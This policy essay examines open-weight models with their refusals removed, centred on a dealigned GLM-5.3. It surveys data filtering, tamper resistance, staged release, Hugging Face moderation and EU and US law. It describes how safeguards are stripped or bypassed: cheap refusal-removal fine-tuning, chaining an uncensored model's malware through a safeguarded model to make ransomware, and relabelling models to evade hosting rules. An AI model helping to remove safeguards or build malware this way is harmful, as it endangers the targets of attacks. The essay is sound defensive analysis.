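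The rise in attacks since September could have been caused by either GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, or Artex, which appeared in the same month. The NCSC gives more weight to the automation than to any new hacking skill. Attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and a typical attacker could already have used the same tools by hand. AI lets attackers search faster and more thoroughly at very low cost. The FBI adds that it lets people with minimal expertise run complicated attacks on several targets at once.

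Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC said three weeks before its warning that AI was uncovering many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. This is compatible with the warning, because an attacker who finds a forgotten password or an unprotected server doesn't need a newly discovered flaw. But the two statements suggest that building new exploits, the most advanced ability of models like GLM-5.3, was not yet causing most of the harm.

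Companies can't fill the gap with their own records, because each sees misuse only of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

Skilled attackers could also use a dealigned model for only part of the work. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware, then used a more capable model with its safeguards intact to turn that code into ransomware. If criminals do the same, the dealigned model's limited ability matters less, because that model only has to write the part that the better one would refuse to write. The better model's provider would see a request to improve existing code.

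Investigators can sometimes find out which models an attacker used. OALABS Research did so for a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies, but that hacker used closed models.

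## What developers, hosting sites and lawmakers can do

Developers have the most control over a model before they release its weights. After that, hosting sites and lawmakers can make modified versions harder to find or riskier to sell, but nobody can recall the copies. Removing refusals takes few resources and leaves most of a model's skill intact, so a lasting safeguard has to limit what the model is capable of doing.

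### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has. A developer can instead remove the text containing that knowledge before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one on ordinary text and the others on text without the biology most relevant to weapons.

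Their filter has two stages. A program checks each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passes about 92% of documents. A small language model reads the rest and classifies them by whether they concern dangerous biology. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training text they skipped the second stage and dropped everything the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

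Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the public exam the researchers used. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the exam that doesn't show the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not measurably drop.

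The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics.

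Filtering pre-training data lasts longer than refusal training because it leaves much less for an attacker to uncover. Removing a model's refusals restores access to whatever it learned in pre-training, but an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the missing subject. Filtering also covers the base model, which refusal training leaves untouched.

Teaching the model doesn't have to take much computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the hourly price implied by Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to cost far more. The exam and its datasets, which contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

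But only one group has to retrain the model, because everyone else can download the result if the group publishes it. So filtering protects better against people working alone than against a community that shares its work.

### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a paper's abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

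This may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it himself, though he may not know which paper he needs or understand it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same is probably true of models. If so, a model without knowledge of dangerous biology would be less helpful even with a web browser. They know of no study that has tested this on large models.

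OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little effect. OpenAI only halved some of the biological material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their word list caught. This may explain why their results differed. Casper and colleagues say precise comparisons are difficult because developers rarely report how much they filtered.

Filtering training data also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that models trained without it were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but not to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. If they are right, filtering will do little to prevent sexual role play or encouragement of violence.

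Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A text filter would also miss what GLM-5.3 learned by practice. A developer could leave out that practice, but the model would then be less useful to defenders and might still learn to exploit flaws as its general coding improved. Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which it calls an open research question.

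The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, had no chat training and were less capable than other open models of their size. GLM-5.3 has over a hundred times as many parameters. Larger models can learn more from each example, so their training data may need stricter filtering to keep them from learning the unwanted material.

O'Brien and colleagues also taught some models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the exam.

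### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer whose model already contains dangerous knowledge can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the defences, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

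The gap is hard to measure because some figures count training steps and others count examples. One step usually covers a batch of examples, so several hundred steps can mean several thousand examples. A more important difference may be that inventors tend to train their models against a narrow class of attacks, while an outsider can choose a different one. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the inventors themselves, who accept that other attacks might work better.

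Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Most of the defences in TamperBench didn't do even that, and some badly damaged the model. Tamper resistance is more likely to help when safeguards would be lost by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes isn't trying to remove the safeguards, so even a weak defence might preserve some refusals.

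### Testing the version that attackers will use

People will remove a model's refusals soon after its release, so a developer needs to know beforehand what the model can do without them, but few report checking. Casper and colleagues read the technical report for the most popular model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that published models in 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens after tampering. Six of the reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. The report on GLM-4.5, an earlier Z.ai model, described none of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. Developers may have done more than they reported. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models.

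Cost doesn't excuse skipping the simplest version of the test. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, a small sum for a company that can train such a model. A full attempt to add dangerous skills costs much more, so a developer might reasonably reserve it for models that are close to a dangerous level.

There is no agreement on which modifications to test. Most studies use fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied tamper-resistant training under deliberate attack by merging or compression. For a model without special defences, I doubt that testing merges would change many release decisions, because merging has added little skill in controlled studies. Merges are still worth testing on a model with such a defence, because the defence could survive fine-tuning but disappear when the model is merged with a related model that lacks it.

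Testing a model helps prevent misuse only if the developer is willing to change the model, delay its release or keep the weights private when the results are bad.

### What two weeks can buy

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after it began selling access to it on 14 August 2026, while it tested the model's safety with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using each company's models with the strongest hacking skills and have set no date for lifting this requirement.

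Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can run the model themselves. Suppose a company needs 60 days to install a fix that is available on the first day of the delay. If the weights come out after 14 days, the company is exposed for 46 days instead of 60. If they come out after four and a half months, roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, it isn't exposed at all. This example leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix.

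While Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights, anyone could pay to use the model on Z.ai's servers, where the company could watch for abuse and close accounts. During the delay, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash. How much this reduced the delay's protection depends on how well Flash can hack, which the article doesn't report.

The developer can also use the time to strengthen the model's refusals, but this is the least durable benefit. Z.ai hardened GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and other people published modified versions within days. A more valuable benefit is that the developer can still withhold the weights if it finds something alarming in the second week.

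A standard waiting period for every model would make little sense. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, could not get a target program to run an attacker's code in any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the closed models. A long delay would have hurt Kimi K3's users more than it protected anyone, while two weeks was probably too short for GLM-5.3. A delay also protects people less if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

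### Opening up in stages

Thinking Machines Lab argues for releasing models in stages rather than after a single delay. A developer might first offer the model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and give vetted defenders early access. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too risky to publish today could become safe enough to publish later, once organisations have better defences.

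The company admits that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The company also has a commercial interest in the plan, since it sells hosted fine-tuning.

Hosted fine-tuning is probably the stage at which a developer can learn most about how people will modify its model. The developer can see what customers try to add and whether they succeed, while it can still withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using the service for this purpose wouldn't want to block harmful training data, because it would then miss the misuse it needs to see. It would therefore have to monitor customers closely and be willing to cut off their access. Careful criminals will wait until they can download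 the weights, so a trial that reveals little misuse is weak evidence that a release is safe.

Developers could also give users only part of a model and run the remaining layers themselves. Users would then need the developer's servers for every answer, which makes the model slower. Attackers can also already reconstruct small hidden portions of a model. Alternatively, developers could encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs they have prepared, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters. None of the ten reports that Casper and colleagues read mentioned staged release of any kind.

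### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Once a model is public, the hosting site has more influence than the developer over who finds modified versions. Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code (reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*). The policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no change between May and October 2026, while open-weight models became much better at hacking.

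The rule doesn't clearly cover a model whose maker only removed its refusals, because it concerns what content is designed for. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still had another dealigned GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page where users must accept conditions. Other people's models advertised for cyberattacks also remained, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

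If the difference was the label, a maker can get around the rule by renaming a model without changing its weights. But labels matter to a novice searching for a hacking model. GitHub also considers how an AI project is configured and marketed when judging whether it breaks the site's rules on abuse material, terrorist content or sexual images made without consent, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. GitHub is more permissive about hacking. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* permits material that both attackers and researchers can use, and allows restrictions only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

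Short of removing a model that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face says it considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or restricting who can download it. Anyone can report a model, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion. That discussion could also draw attention to the model.

A clearer rule might not be enough. Hugging Face's policy plainly forbids sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found image tools on the site that broke it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Staff have to find such models among a vast number of others, and Casper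 and colleagues list testing thousands of models at once as an unsolved problem.

When a site removes a model, copies often remain on other accounts and sites. In 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors. Such pressure can also work on businesses that don't depend on a hosting site. In September 2026, heise online reported that a start-up was making money from models with their refusals removed. A company like that needs to take payments from customers, unlike a hobbyist who gives models away.

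Removal can help even if it is incomplete. Three accounts publish about half of the compressed copies of dealigned models, so acting on a few accounts could make such models noticeably harder to find. Removal could also work better for the largest models. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which few people can afford to host for thousands of others to download. But a compressed copy is smaller, and an experienced team can repeat the edit from the official weights, so removal mostly stops people who couldn't have made the model themselves.

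### Tracing a modified model

Better ways of identifying models would help investigators find out whether dealigned models are behind real attacks. Researchers can already compare two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other. Tracing every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and the methods don't yet handle merges, which have several parents. A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable.

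Investigators may not need to trace every model on a hosting site. If they seize an attacker's computer with a model on it, they need to compare that file with only a few likely originals. They won't have the file if the attacker ran the model on a rented server and then wiped it.

### Patches for people who want refusals back

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may not know that the fine-tuning weakened its refusals. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) developed a patch for such models that needs no training. They find a direction linked to safe behaviour in the original assistant and turn it into a small adapter, which strengthens that behaviour in models fine-tuned from the same original. The method uses the idea behind abliteration in reverse.

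They tested it on eight models related to a one-billion-parameter Llama assistant. On average, these models scored 4.9 points lower than the assistant on safety, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points, making them safer than the original. It had little effect on general ability or on how often they refused harmless requests. Across safety, hacking, unnecessary refusals and general ability together, the patch recovered about 55% of what the models had lost. With Qwen models it recovered about 36%, and gains in safety reduced usefulness more.

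The average loss is misleading, however, because two of the eight models account for most of it, and one of those is the base model, which never had the assistant's safety training. The other six lost 1.3 points on average. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so either the edit did little or the small original model rarely refused requests to begin with.

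Anyone can remove the patch as easily as attach it, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands an attacker who has the weights. They also warn that publishing such patches is risky, presumably because someone could use a patch that strengthens refusal to find where to weaken it. The patch is useful to a business that wants a safe model and has no reason to remove the patch.

### Europe's threshold for modifiers

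The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and someone who changes another company's model can become legally responsible for the result. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 explain when. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

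computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original model

A modifier often can't know how much compute went into training the original model. For those cases, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives substitute figures of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Removing refusals falls far below the first of these. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of chip time. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of a widely used Nvidia chip, the edit took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or one four-hundredth of the threshold. Averaging two models of that size takes about 1.5 × 10¹² operations, less than a trillionth of the threshold. At the price Anthropic paid, even the million-dollar budget OpenAI imagined for an attacker would buy only around half the computation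 needed to reach the threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet its threshold. The same article says that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case. That may leave room to treat dealigning a model as a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it took. The FAQ mentions only the computing test, so a regulator who tried this could expect a legal challenge.

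A modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The threshold doesn't apply when the original developer trains a model further, because the result counts as the same model. GLM-5.3 would therefore presumably count as the same model as GLM-5.2, although it scored more than twice as high on one test of building exploits.

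Lowering the computing threshold enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover hospitals and law firms that fine-tune models for ordinary work. The amount of computing used can help estimate how much capability a modification could have added, but it doesn't reliably show whether the modification removed safeguards. A rule aimed at models without safeguards would have to be based on what the modification does or how people distribute it.

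Lawmakers have begun to do this for sexual images. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act widen its restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Britain has passed a law against distributing tools that make sexual images without consent, though Transformer reported in June that it was not yet in force. Hacking is a harder case because a penetration tester and a thief can use the same model.

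The Commission's powers over developers may matter more than its rules for modifiers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It could evaluate what an open-weight model does without its refusals, but restricting access later would leave existing copies in use. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Act is due to take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

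### The debate in Washington

American law already punishes breaking into computers, whatever software the attacker uses. Sharing sexual images of people without their consent is also illegal, but Transformer found in June that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. In summer 2026, Washington was debating a much broader ban, on open-weight AI itself, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony*.

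A US ban on publishing weights would bind American developers, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The United States has more influence over hosting, since Hugging Face is an American company. If Hugging Face had to remove Z.ai's GLM-5.3, ordinary users would find the model much harder to get. Z.ai could still publish it elsewhere, and anyone who had already downloaded it could keep and share it.

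Such a ban would also hurt defenders. After a break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because a hosted model had refused to help. A ban would have kept law-abiding companies from using GLM-5.2 without stopping criminals who already had a copy.
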